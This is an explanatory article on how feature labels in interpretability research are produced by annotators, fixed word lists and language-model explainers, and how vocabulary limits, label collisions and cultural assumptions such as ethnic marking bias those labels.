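# How the Labeler's Words and Cultural Assumptions Shape Descriptions of Learned Features

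## How a learned feature gets its name

A feature label is a short phrase, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", that describes what one internal part of a neural network responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use these labels to search a network, follow its computation on a given input and look for signs of unsafe behavior. A person or a second model writes each label after examining the network's numerical activity beside the inputs that produced it, so the label reflects the writer's vocabulary and assumptions as well as that activity. Few studies have looked directly for cultural bias in feature labels. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists the biases of labeling models among the questions for future work. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from related research on how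 people and models describe images and annotate text.

### Neurons, features and top-activating examples

A neuron is a unit that takes in values from many other units and puts out one number (Feucht and Bau, *Neuron Interpretation*, 2024). That number, the neuron's activation, changes with the input. If it rises for pictures of dogs and stays near zero for everything else, "dogs" is a sensible label. Many neurons are harder to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short phrase covers.

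Researchers deal with such mixtures by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the first. The SAE rewrites each snapshot of activity as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activation values for one input, b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction for this input. Training favors an accurate reconstruction of x and penalizes the total strength, so for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues used this method to split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece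 of a word). The term "feature" covers anything inside a network whose activity rises for some inputs and not for others, including both neurons and SAE directions.

Because nobody can read every input that activates a feature, researchers run a large collection of texts or images through the network, rank the inputs by how strongly each one activates the feature, and keep the top ones. These top-activating examples are usually the labeler's main evidence. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they display from the top 20 inputs for each feature. For the feature they named "Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest inputs are essentially all references to the bridge, but similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments also activate it more weakly, so the label fits the strong activations better than the weak ones.

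### One feature from record to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that labels SAE features automatically. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each feature was active. One feature, for example, was active on excerpts such as "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". They then passed active excerpts to an explainer, the language model that writes the label. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. In the standard set-up, the explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active words marked and a list of how strongly the feature was active on each one. It is told to describe concisely what the excerpts have in common.

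The explainer's answer began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention a return, a reversal or a shift. The excerpts did not require that wording. In one of them, "and a return of responsibility", the word "return" is a noun, and the plainer label "going back" would fit all four excerpts quoted here. The instructions give the explainer the role of a researcher studying patterns in language, which may have led it to use grammatical terms.

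A prompt can shape a label more directly than that. To show what a good answer looks like, Paulo and colleagues include a worked example with three excerpts containing idioms, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." All three excerpts may be cheerful, but three are too few to show whether the feature also activates on gloomy idioms. An explainer that imitated this example would mention mood in labels that don't need it.

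Most pipelines then score the label. A scorer, usually another language model but sometimes a person, receives the label and a new set of excerpts without the recorded activity, and predicts where the feature is active. Researchers compare the prediction with the record, and a closer match earns a higher score. For the feature above, the scorer gave three of the five new excerpts a 1 for "active" and the other two a 0 for "silent". The score measures only how well the label predicts activity, which is a narrower question than whether its words are well chosen.

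### Who writes the label

A program can assign labels from a fixed list of concepts. Researchers draw up the list and gather inputs that show each concept. The program measures how well each concept matches the feature's activity and uses the name of the best match as the label. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed list can miss things the network has learned that the researchers did not think to include.

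A person who studies the examples can write any description, including one that no list contains, but this takes a great deal of labor. Feldhus and Kopf tabulate sixteen labeling studies. People wrote the descriptions in only two of them, and language models wrote the rest. A language model prompted with examples can word descriptions as freely as a person and costs very little. Paulo and colleagues put the price at $200 for a million features. Earlier systems such as MILAN (2022) had already generated free-form phrases for features of image models.

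Labeling by language model spread after May 2023, when OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who modified OpenAI's code for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest peak activations, laid out as a long column of tokens and activation values. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and OpenAI judged most of those neurons not very interesting. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper behind the release, also compared GPT-4's labels with labels written by contractors and found GPT-4's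 were worse. A few months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reported high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence. OpenAI also noted that a neuron may represent a concept for which people have no word.

Lee and colleagues then changed only the layout of the evidence, replacing the column of numbers with the plain excerpts followed by a list of the most active words. Five members of the team rated the labels without knowing which layout had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average rating rose from about 3.5 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. With GPT-4, the two layouts scored about the same. The weaker explainer's choice of words thus depended on the layout, which has nothing to do with the feature.

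Current pipelines differ from OpenAI's in several ways. Many label SAE features instead of neurons. Paulo and colleagues also sample examples from across a feature's activity range, which can change the label considerably. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or shield. The wider sample also contained "buff" and "Buffy", the name from the television series. A scorer using the label written from the wider sample identified active excerpts with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the narrower label. Their scoring includes excerpts where the feature is inactive, so a label that fits almost any text scores badly. The gap between machine and human labelers has also narrowed. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as labels written by a person.

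Other changes affect the labeler's evidence and the length of its answer. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe MAIA, an agent that labels features of image models by generating and editing pictures and checking the feature's response before choosing a description. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, presents an explainer that also receives the tokens a feature makes more likely in the model's output and is instructed not to pad its answer. It labeled one feature "sounds", where the older method had used 23 words. Lin concedes that such brevity may lose subtle patterns in longer texts. A one-word label also leaves less room for unsupported detail, but it makes the description depend entirely on the choice of that word.

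### Directories and their users

The public can read these labels in online directories such as Neuronpedia, the open-source platform for which Lin's explainer was built. According to its *Introduction*, Neuronpedia holds 8.6 million neurons from ten models as well as SAE features. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, including by similarity to the label's text. A researcher who types "crime" will therefore find the features whose labelers chose words close to "crime", and may miss a feature that behaves the same way but has a different label.

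Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, which shows the label alongside statistics and examples. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, explains that visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or type in new text to see whether the feature responds. Some labels have a score, but many do not. Labeling can involve little human input. For example, one feature of Llama 3.1 8B is labeled "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". Its page credits the label to GPT-4o mini, prompted in the manner of OpenAI's 2023 work, and records that a bot requested it. The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes in the model's output, such as "explanation", "explain" and "understandable". These tokens support the idea of explaining, but none refers to machine learning, so that part of the label rests on whatever excerpts GPT-4o mini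 received.

In June 2025 Lin reported a record of 100,000 automated requests a day to Neuronpedia. Labels from the new method also appear by default when a user points at a feature in the site's attribution graphs for the model Gemma 2 2B, which diagram the steps the model takes to reach its next token. Many of these users read the label and never open the examples.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used up to 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia to train language models to name a feature from its direction alone, with no examples, so the models learned the wording of earlier explainers. Before training, Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from one SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the top-activating examples showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the published label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. The sample covers one layer of one model and relies on their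 own judgment, so it doesn't give an error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole, but because of these results they filtered the labels before using them.

### Three ways for a label to go wrong

A study of wording needs more than a count of accurate and inaccurate labels, because labels fail in different ways and each kind of failure needs its own check. A label may have the wrong extension, meaning that it picks out the wrong set of inputs. It may contain an unwarranted inference, which the evidence shown does not support. Or it may carry an unwelcome connotation, a judgment or association that goes beyond the word's extension.

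Interpretability researchers are most familiar with errors of extension, in which a label covers too many or too few inputs. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many inputs where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out the inputs with "won't".

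All three faults can arise from the same evidence. For example, an image model might have a feature whose twenty top-activating examples are photographs of young men in a street. Some of the men are standing, others are walking, and a few wear hooded tops. Nothing else notable is happening. On a wider sample, the feature does not activate for women, older men or young men indoors, so "young men in a street" is a fair label.

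The label "People outdoors" is too broad because it includes hikers and families on a beach, while "Young men in hooded tops" is too narrow. Comparing the labels with the feature's recorded activity reveals both mistakes.

The label "gang members" is an unwarranted inference, because no photograph shows that anyone belongs to a gang. "Students on their way home" is equally unsupported, though fewer people would object to it. To catch either error, a checker has to go back to the photographs and look for what supports each word. The feature's recorded activity is less helpful, because a scorer that associates gangs with young men in streets could predict that activity quite well from the label "gang members", and the label would get a good score.

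Connotation is harder to check. "Youths in a street" and "lads in a street" describe roughly the same photographs as "young men in a street" and make no further claim about them. But to many British readers, "youths" suggests trouble and "lads" sounds affectionate, while readers elsewhere may notice neither connotation. Neither the photographs nor the activity record can show which word is right, so the evidence has to come from the people who read the label.

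A single word can combine the faults. In the label "young men loitering," the word "loitering" leaves out the men who are walking, implies an aimlessness that a still photograph cannot show, and expresses disapproval. Changing it to "standing" would remove the aimlessness and the disapproval but still leave out the men who are walking.

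## The stock of words a labeler can draw on

A labeler's vocabulary is the set of labels it can produce or habitually does produce. Some programs can only pick from a fixed list. A person or a language model could write almost any phrase, but in practice each uses a much smaller set. Either limit narrows the options before the labeler judges which is most accurate, because it can only choose among the phrases it considers.

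### Fixed lists

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early method for labeling image features automatically, shows how researchers build such a list. Bau and colleagues combined five existing image datasets into one collection called Broden. Most of the images came with outlines showing which pixels belonged to a cat, a leg or a patch of wood, and a program added one of eleven color names to every pixel. The researchers then merged the names so that each corresponded to an English word. They ignored positions such as "left" and "top" and dropped any name with fewer than ten images. Pixels that one dataset called "left front cat leg" therefore went under "cat", "leg" and, if the cat was black, "black". The final vocabulary had 1,197 labels.

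To label a unit of a network, the program marks the image areas where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 percent. It then scores each concept by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marked areas and the concept's outlines divided by the area covered by either. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label if its score exceeds 0.04.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it responds to something missing from Broden. Their test with human raters suggests how often this happens. For units that people had already agreed on how to describe, they asked raters whether the program's labels and the human ones fitted the images. In the highest layer tested, where many units respond to objects and parts of objects, raters accepted 71 percent of the program's labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the lowest layer, where units respond to colors and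 simple patterns, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's color and texture words were good enough for only a minority of these units. The list has 47 textures and eleven colors, and the colors follow English usage. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, but a feature that responded to only one of them would be labeled "blue" in Broden.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) made it possible to use much longer word lists. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to measure how well each word fits each image. It then labels a neuron with the word whose fit across the images best matches the neuron's activity. Because nobody has to outline anything in the images, any text file can serve as the list. The default is a file from the code-sharing site GitHub that contains the 20,000 most common English words.

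In one experiment, Oikarinen and Weng changed only the list and kept the network, the images and the matching procedure the same. They labeled neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class, so the class name can serve as the correct label. They measured how close each label's meaning was to the class name, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| List of possible labels | Average similarity to the class name |
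|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names themselves | 0.97 |

The list in the last row is a special case, since it contains every correct answer and little else. For hidden neurons, nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so nobody can write such a list.

The program may not choose the right word even when it is on the list. One neuron that probably detects stripes received the label "zebra", although the program used "stripes" for other neurons. Another received "underwater" where "blue" would have been closer, and human annotators made the same mistake. A list can also supply a name for something that none of the images show. Oikarinen and Weng labeled 59 neurons that detect bird species, using a set of images that contained no birds, and the program named the right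 species for 22 of them. It identified herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The correct labels are impressive, but a user who checked any of the 59 labels against the images would find no support for it.

Newer methods try to go beyond a predefined list of labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) begins with 1,000 class names and then has a language model propose further labels. An image generator draws five pictures of each proposal, the program records how strongly the neuron responds to them, and the language model receives the scores before making its next proposal. This process changed one neuron's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25 percent of the concepts that LINE found were missing from predefined lists, with a high of 44 percent. The vocabulary is still limited by what the language model tends to propose and what the image generator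 can draw.

### Names for people in ImageNet

The 1,000 class names used in both of these studies come from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images sorted under some 22,000 English nouns. Its builders took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words compiled in the twentieth century. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, audited the 2,832 ImageNet categories that name kinds of people. These categories name sets of photographs, not learned features, so the audit's findings apply only to labelers that use the same list or a similar one.

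Twelve graduate students from four countries marked a category as unsafe if its name was offensive, like a slur, or could cause offense when misapplied, like a religion or a sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 of the categories, or 56 percent. ImageNet's builders had already tried to remove offensive names in 2009, but had relied on the warnings in WordNet's definitions. Online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the remaining 1,239 names brought an image to mind. Only 158 names averaged 4 or higher. Those that averaged less included "vegetarian", "policyholder" and "great-niece".

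The full list thus contains more than a thousand inoffensive words that describe people in ways a photograph can hardly show. These words have photographs anyway because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for any term, and annotators tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows the thing named. For "Bahamian", the pictures might show people in traditional costume. A network trained on them could learn to detect the costume, and its output would still be called "Bahamian". Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories and found that it could recognize many that supposedly cannot be pictured. It identified "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89 percent accuracy because many of the pictures showed old artifacts.

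The ratings also reflect who the raters were. "Cotter", a word for a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliarity. "Bridegroom" scored a perfect 5.0, though they describe the imagery it arouses as highly culturally biased. They caution that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, so another group of students might have judged different words offensive.

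The 1,000-name version of ImageNet has the opposite problem, with only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A program restricted to this list would have no word for a nurse or a child and would have to name something else in the picture. The list also affects what counts as a correct label. In Oikarinen and Weng's experiment, "bridegroom" is the right answer for the bridegroom neuron, even if that neuron responds only to the wedding clothes of one culture.

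### How annotators' habits enter a formula

MILAN, a system that wrote free-form phrases for image features, took its vocabulary from paid annotators rather than a list. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) took about 20,000 neurons from seven image models and showed the 15 top-activating images for each one to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers highlighted the active regions and asked the workers to summarize everything inside them in one sentence. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each label and earned eight cents for it. For one neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

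Hernandez and colleagues used the resulting 60,000 labels to train two models. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person who saw the examples E would describe them with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any neuron at all. MILAN combines them into a score called weighted pointwise mutual information:

wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

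The first term favors phrases that people would use for these examples. The second favors phrases that people seldom use otherwise, so that a specific label can score higher than a vague one. At full weight (λ = 1), the second term also penalizes common words such as "the", and the labels become ungrammatical, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2. MILAN also scores only 50 candidates that are highly probable under p(d|E), so a phrase that annotators almost never use will not be scored.

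This formula measures what annotators would be likely to write, not directly whether a phrase is accurate, so a label's score depends partly on their habits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron responds mainly to the faces of Asian people, and that annotators describe its images as "faces" with probability 0.20 and as "Asian faces" with probability 0.12. Across all neurons, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "Asian faces" scores ln 0.12 − 0.2 × ln 0.001 = −2.12 + 1.38 = −0.74. The table compares this score with the score for "faces", and with the score "Asian faces" would get from annotators who mention ethnicity half as often.

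| Label | Probability for these examples | Probability for any neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faces" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.83 |
| "Asian faces" | 0.12 | 0.001 | −0.74 |
| "Asian faces", from annotators who mention ethnicity half as often | 0.06 | 0.001 | −1.43 |

"Asian faces" wins narrowly with the first group of annotators but loses with the second, although the neuron and its images are the same. A drop in the probability from 0.12 to just below 0.11 would be enough to change the result.

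Annotators who mention ethnicity less often would probably do so for every neuron, which would also halve the 0.001. The score would then be −1.29, and "Asian faces" would still lose, because λ = 0.2 cancels only a fifth of the change. With λ = 1, the two changes would cancel exactly, and "Asian faces" would win with either group. Setting λ to 0.2 keeps MILAN's labels grammatical, but it also preserves most of the effect of the annotators' reluctance. Such a case is plausible, since Hernandez and colleagues found neurons that respond more to the faces of particular groups.

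CLIP-Dissect uses a related formula without any annotators. CLIP supplies the probability that a word fits an image, and the program estimates a word's general probability from how well the word fits the other neurons in the same layer. The labels still reflect the habits of the people who wrote the texts that CLIP learned from.

### Fewer words at each step

Hernandez and colleagues compared the human labels with those MILAN wrote for neurons it had not seen in training, and found that MILAN used a much smaller vocabulary than the people it learned from.

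| | Human annotators | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | about 4,600 | about 1,000 |
| Average length in words | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Share of adjectives | 9.4% | 19.8% |

The human labels contain roughly twice as much text, and longer texts contain more distinct words, but this can explain only part of the gap. In one test, MILAN learned from the labels for one type of network and then used 326 distinct words to describe all 7,808 neurons in another type of network. The annotators had used 1,970 distinct words for a single layer with 2,048 of those neurons.

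One would expect this kind of loss from a model that learns to predict typical descriptions. If one annotator in fifty can name a particular garment and the others write "cloth", the model will mostly learn "cloth". Some of MILAN's failures fit this pattern. Where a person wrote "sea life", MILAN wrote "similar color patterns", and where a person wrote "the crowd", it wrote "athletes". "Similar color patterns" is vague, but "athletes" shows that a small vocabulary can also produce specific errors.

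Today's language models have far larger vocabularies than MILAN, but they too may rely on stock phrases. When Meng and colleagues filtered the published labels from Neuronpedia, they told the language model judging them to be cautious about vague labels such as "things", "terms", "descriptions" and "important words". The warning suggests the researchers had seen or expected such labels, though it doesn't show how common such labels are.

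### Many features, one label

If labelers reuse the same phrases, many different features will get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a public set of labels for SAE features. Experts wrote the labels for an earlier study of two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. McCann counts 722 features but only 235 different labels. (The counts given for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate McCann mentions does not explain the difference.) The label "plural nouns" appears on 101 features, and 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other.

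McCann also expresses the loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To single out one feature among eight takes three such questions, or 3 bits, because each answer halves the number of candidates. Now suppose that the eight features share two labels, "plural nouns" and "verbs", with four features each. Reading the label narrows eight candidates to four, which resolves 1 bit and leaves 2 unresolved. If "plural nouns" covered seven of the features and "verbs" only one, the label would resolve just 0.54 bits on average, because it would usually be the uninformative one. In general, for N features of which n(a) carry the label a, the information resolved is

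log₂ N − Σ (n(a)/N) · log₂ n(a)

where the sum runs over all the labels.

Fully identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 of these, or 70 percent, leaving 2.85 bits, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven features. Even if the experts had used their 235 labels equally often, the labels would have provided at most 7.88 bits. So more than half of the shortfall comes from having too few labels, and the rest comes from using a few of them so often.

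The count treats two labels as the same only if they match exactly, so it misses some repetition. "Promotes plural verbs" appears on 18 features, "predicts plural verbs" on 14 and "promotes plural verb forms" on nine. A reader could hardly tell from these phrases how the three groups differ.

### Where the labeled features came from

The 70 percent is hard to generalize because the experts did not choose features at random. The labels come from a project to find the features responsible for particular behaviors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia 70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's choice between "is" and "are", and kept the features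 with large effects. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes that researchers had found features for the same task in Gemma 2 2B by 2025.

This method selects features that carry information about singular and plural, so labels about grammatical number are expected. Of the 15 most common labels in McCann's table, 13 concern grammatical number, and these 13 cover 307 of the 722 features. The other two are "she" and "he", probably because Marks and colleagues also studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from biographies and relied heavily on gender.

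The collision rate can be roughly corrected using McCann's published counts. Without those 13 labels, 415 features remain, with 222 labels. These labels provide about 86 percent of the information needed to identify a feature, compared with 70 percent for the full set. Removing the most common labels will always raise this figure, but there is a good reason to remove them here, since the task explains why they are so common. So the selection inflates the collision rate considerably, but it does not account for all of it, because about 69 percent of the remaining features still share a label.

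McCann concedes that Gemma's labels resolve less than Pythia's (62 against 81 percent) largely because more of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area, but maintains that collision does not depend on the set of features. A random sample of features would test this better. McCann also expects machine-written labels to collide more often than the experts' but did not measure this. The prediction could be wrong for exact matches, because the experts' labels average only three words and many explainers write much longer ones. Lin's newer method, which produces labels as short as "sounds", seems more prone to collisions.

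Some shared labels may also be harmless. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) observes that SAEs trained on different layers of a model will probably find many of the same features. A model that keeps track of whether a subject is plural must carry this information from layer to layer, so "plural nouns" may be the right label in each one. McCann replies that features in different layers are separate parts of the network even when they share a label, but accepts that some of the repetition may reflect the model and not the labeling. The repetition matters to someone who wants to switch off one particular feature, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents plurals.

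The experts' own notes show that not all the "plural nouns" features are duplicates. The notes describe one feature as active in algebra, and mention scientific contexts for another and multiple languages for a third. The experts left these differences out of the labels, so anyone who searches by label will miss them.

Marks and colleagues asked members of an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to describe features, including 30 from the verb agreement task. These annotators often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". They also rated features from the biography task as easier to interpret than those from the agreement task (81.5 against 62.3 out of 100). This may be because they were looking for topics, or the biography features may have been clearer. Marks and colleagues suspect that the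 instructions contributed to the mistakes and acknowledge that their choice of annotators influenced the results.

### Testing a label against similar features

Ordinary scoring does not reveal these collisions, because it checks each label only against the activity of its own feature. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 101 features reasonably well, all 101 labels can get a good score. McCann proves that two features with the same label and exactly the same activity must get equal scores. This extreme case is not very troubling, since no description of the activity could tell such features apart. The practical problem arises with features that are similar but not identical, because a test that uses random text for the inactive examples will seldom include the passages on which they differ.

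McCann's proposed discrimination score uses those passages. For each feature, the program finds the other features that are active on the most similar set of texts. It then pairs a text that activates the first feature but not a similar one with a text that activates the similar one but not the first. A language model is given the first feature's label and estimates how likely that feature is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates the first feature gets the higher estimate. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.

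Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and a similar one to plural nouns in news reports. "The polynomials" activates the first and "the voters" the second. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the language model can only guess which one activates the first feature. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it would choose correctly almost every time.

McCann suggests comparing each feature with eight others, using four pairs of texts for each, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score. A method that needs less computation is to divide the ordinary score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. But an explainer could avoid this penalty by writing "nouns in the plural", and a good label would score lower whenever someone gave it to another feature.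 The discrimination score avoids both problems, although it would still penalize accurate labels for nearly identical features. McCann describes the procedure but has not tested it.

The discrimination score would also change which words are worth including. If one feature responds to the faces of Asian people and a similar one to other faces, "faces" would score about 0.5 and "Asian faces" much higher, even if annotators rarely mention ethnicity. With MILAN's formula, either label could score higher, depending on who wrote the training data. But any word that helps separate the two sets of images would raise the discrimination score, including a stereotype that happens to match the difference.

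## Describing people: what is seen and what is assumed

Labels for features that respond to people can go wrong in ways that labels for stripes or plural nouns seldom do, because labelers have expectations about people and tend to write them down. An unwarranted inference is a statement that might be true but can't be confirmed from the evidence, such as calling a man photographed in a workshop a graphic designer. A plain error is a statement that the evidence contradicts, such as mentioning a glass of beer when the table is bare. Marking means naming a trait such as ethnicity or sex for some groups but not for the group taken as the default. "Asian baby" may be an accurate caption, so someone would notice the marking only by comparing many captions and finding that white babies are just called "babies".

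Researchers have measured these habits mostly in captions. A caption describes one photograph, so the findings apply only by analogy to feature labels, which describe what many pictures have in common. The analogy is fairly close for MILAN, which was trained on labels written by online workers much like those who write captions.

### Six kinds of guess

Flickr30K is a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions written by online workers. Researchers use it to train captioning systems. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) inspected the captions and found that some include things the pictures don't show, contrary to what the dataset's makers had assumed. One photograph shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. One worker wrote roughly that. Three others described a manager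 and an employee, though nothing in the picture establishes that either person manages the other. They wrote that a boss was scolding his worker, that a manager was discussing an employee's job performance, and that the woman's boss was criticizing her. The fifth worker wrote that the two were talking about work.

Van Miltenburg sorts such guesses into six types.

| Type | What the photograph shows | What workers wrote |
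|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman looking at each other | A boss scolding a worker |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person, not necessarily in the United States | "African-American" |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | People watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He is doing it to have fun |
| Relation | Older people with children around them | Parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | A graphics designer |

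The workers were instructed not to make unfounded assumptions (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018, *Talking about other people*). The guidelines for Crossmodal-3600, a set of captions in 36 languages, are more permissive (reprinted in Berger and Ponti, 2024, *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*). They allow any reasonable assumption that the image does not contradict, so a worker may write "families" for a mixed group of adults and children.

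The looser rule may suit captions, where a wrong guess misdescribes one picture, but it suits feature labels less well. A feature whose top examples show adults with children may respond just as strongly to a teacher with a class, and the label "families" would mislead people who search for it.

### Who gets an adjective

To study marking, van Miltenburg searched the captions for "baby" preceded by words such as "Asian", "white" or "black", and then sorted all 697 photographs whose captions mention a baby. Ninety-one of these showed no baby or a baby who fitted none of the three groups. The shares in the third column below are calculated from the published counts.

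| Babies in the photograph | Photographs | Photographs with an ethnic marker | Average share of the five captions with a marker, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (just under 1%) | 20% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (5%) | 60% |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11%) | 40% |

The contrast is large but rests on only twelve marked photographs, and the search would have missed phrases such as "Asian infant". Most of the Asian and black babies were also unmarked by this count, so the captions show a difference in rates, not a fixed rule. A single caption would not have been enough to show this difference because, as Van Miltenburg notes, someone who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a helpful detail.

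Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared captions of 1,014 Flickr30K photographs by Dutch, German and American workers to find out whether the habit was specific to English. In all three languages, workers often described non-white people with adjectives such as "black" or "Asian". The Dutch and German workers mentioned that someone was white only to distinguish that person from someone else in the picture, while the American captions contained five exceptions. Workers in all three languages also made unwarranted inferences, such as taking an older woman for a grandmother, and one German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

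Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers treat the largest ethnic group in their country as the default. They also suggest that workers mention ethnicity when people wear traditional clothes meant to show which group they belong to, or when a picture is so dull that there is little else to write about. White people are the majority in all three countries, so the comparison cannot show whether workers elsewhere do the same. The paper does cite reports that Chinese workers described a woman as middle-aged where English-speaking workers had called her Asian, and that Japanese workers called Western scenes "foreign" so often that the organizers banned the word.

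*How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) complicates this explanation with a more controlled experiment. It used 597 portraits of people in the same gray T-shirt against a white background, looking straight at the camera with a neutral expression. The people in the portraits had stated their own race and gender. Workers in India and the United States described each portrait in ten words or short phrases. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

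| Person in the portrait | Workers in India | Workers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62% | 62% |
| Asian men | 51% | 58% |
| Black men | 44% | 42% |
| Black women | 35% | 40% |
| Latino men | 31% | 31% |
| Latina women | 29% | 39% |
| White men | 29% | 39% |
| White women | 30% | 28% |

Indian workers mentioned race for white faces about as seldom as American workers did, which suggests that workers weren't simply treating their own country's majority as the default. The Indian workers may have been writing in English for an audience they imagined as Western, or they may have seen many white faces in films and advertising. Workers mentioned race about equally often for Latino and white portraits, so the division is not simply between white people and everyone else. They also mentioned race for roughly a third of the white portraits when asked for ten tags.

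Among American workers, the first tag referred to race for 15 percent of Asian men and 5 percent of white men. Tags about character, mood or attractiveness came later, and it took ten tags before about half of the descriptions contained one. Otterbacher and colleagues therefore suggest asking for shorter descriptions. A strict word limit on feature labels might remove guesses about character but leave the ethnic adjective.

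### What people mention in a scene

Culture also affects which parts of a picture people mention. Berger and Ponti summarize a 2001 experiment in which Masuda and Nisbett asked Japanese and American participants to describe animated underwater scenes. The Japanese participants made more statements about the surroundings and how things related to one another. Senzaki and colleagues found the same difference between Japanese and Canadians in 2014, and in 2016 found it was stronger in adults than in children. Miyamoto and colleagues (2006) traced part of the difference to the environment. Photographs taken in Japan contained more objects, and Americans paid more attention to context after looking at them.

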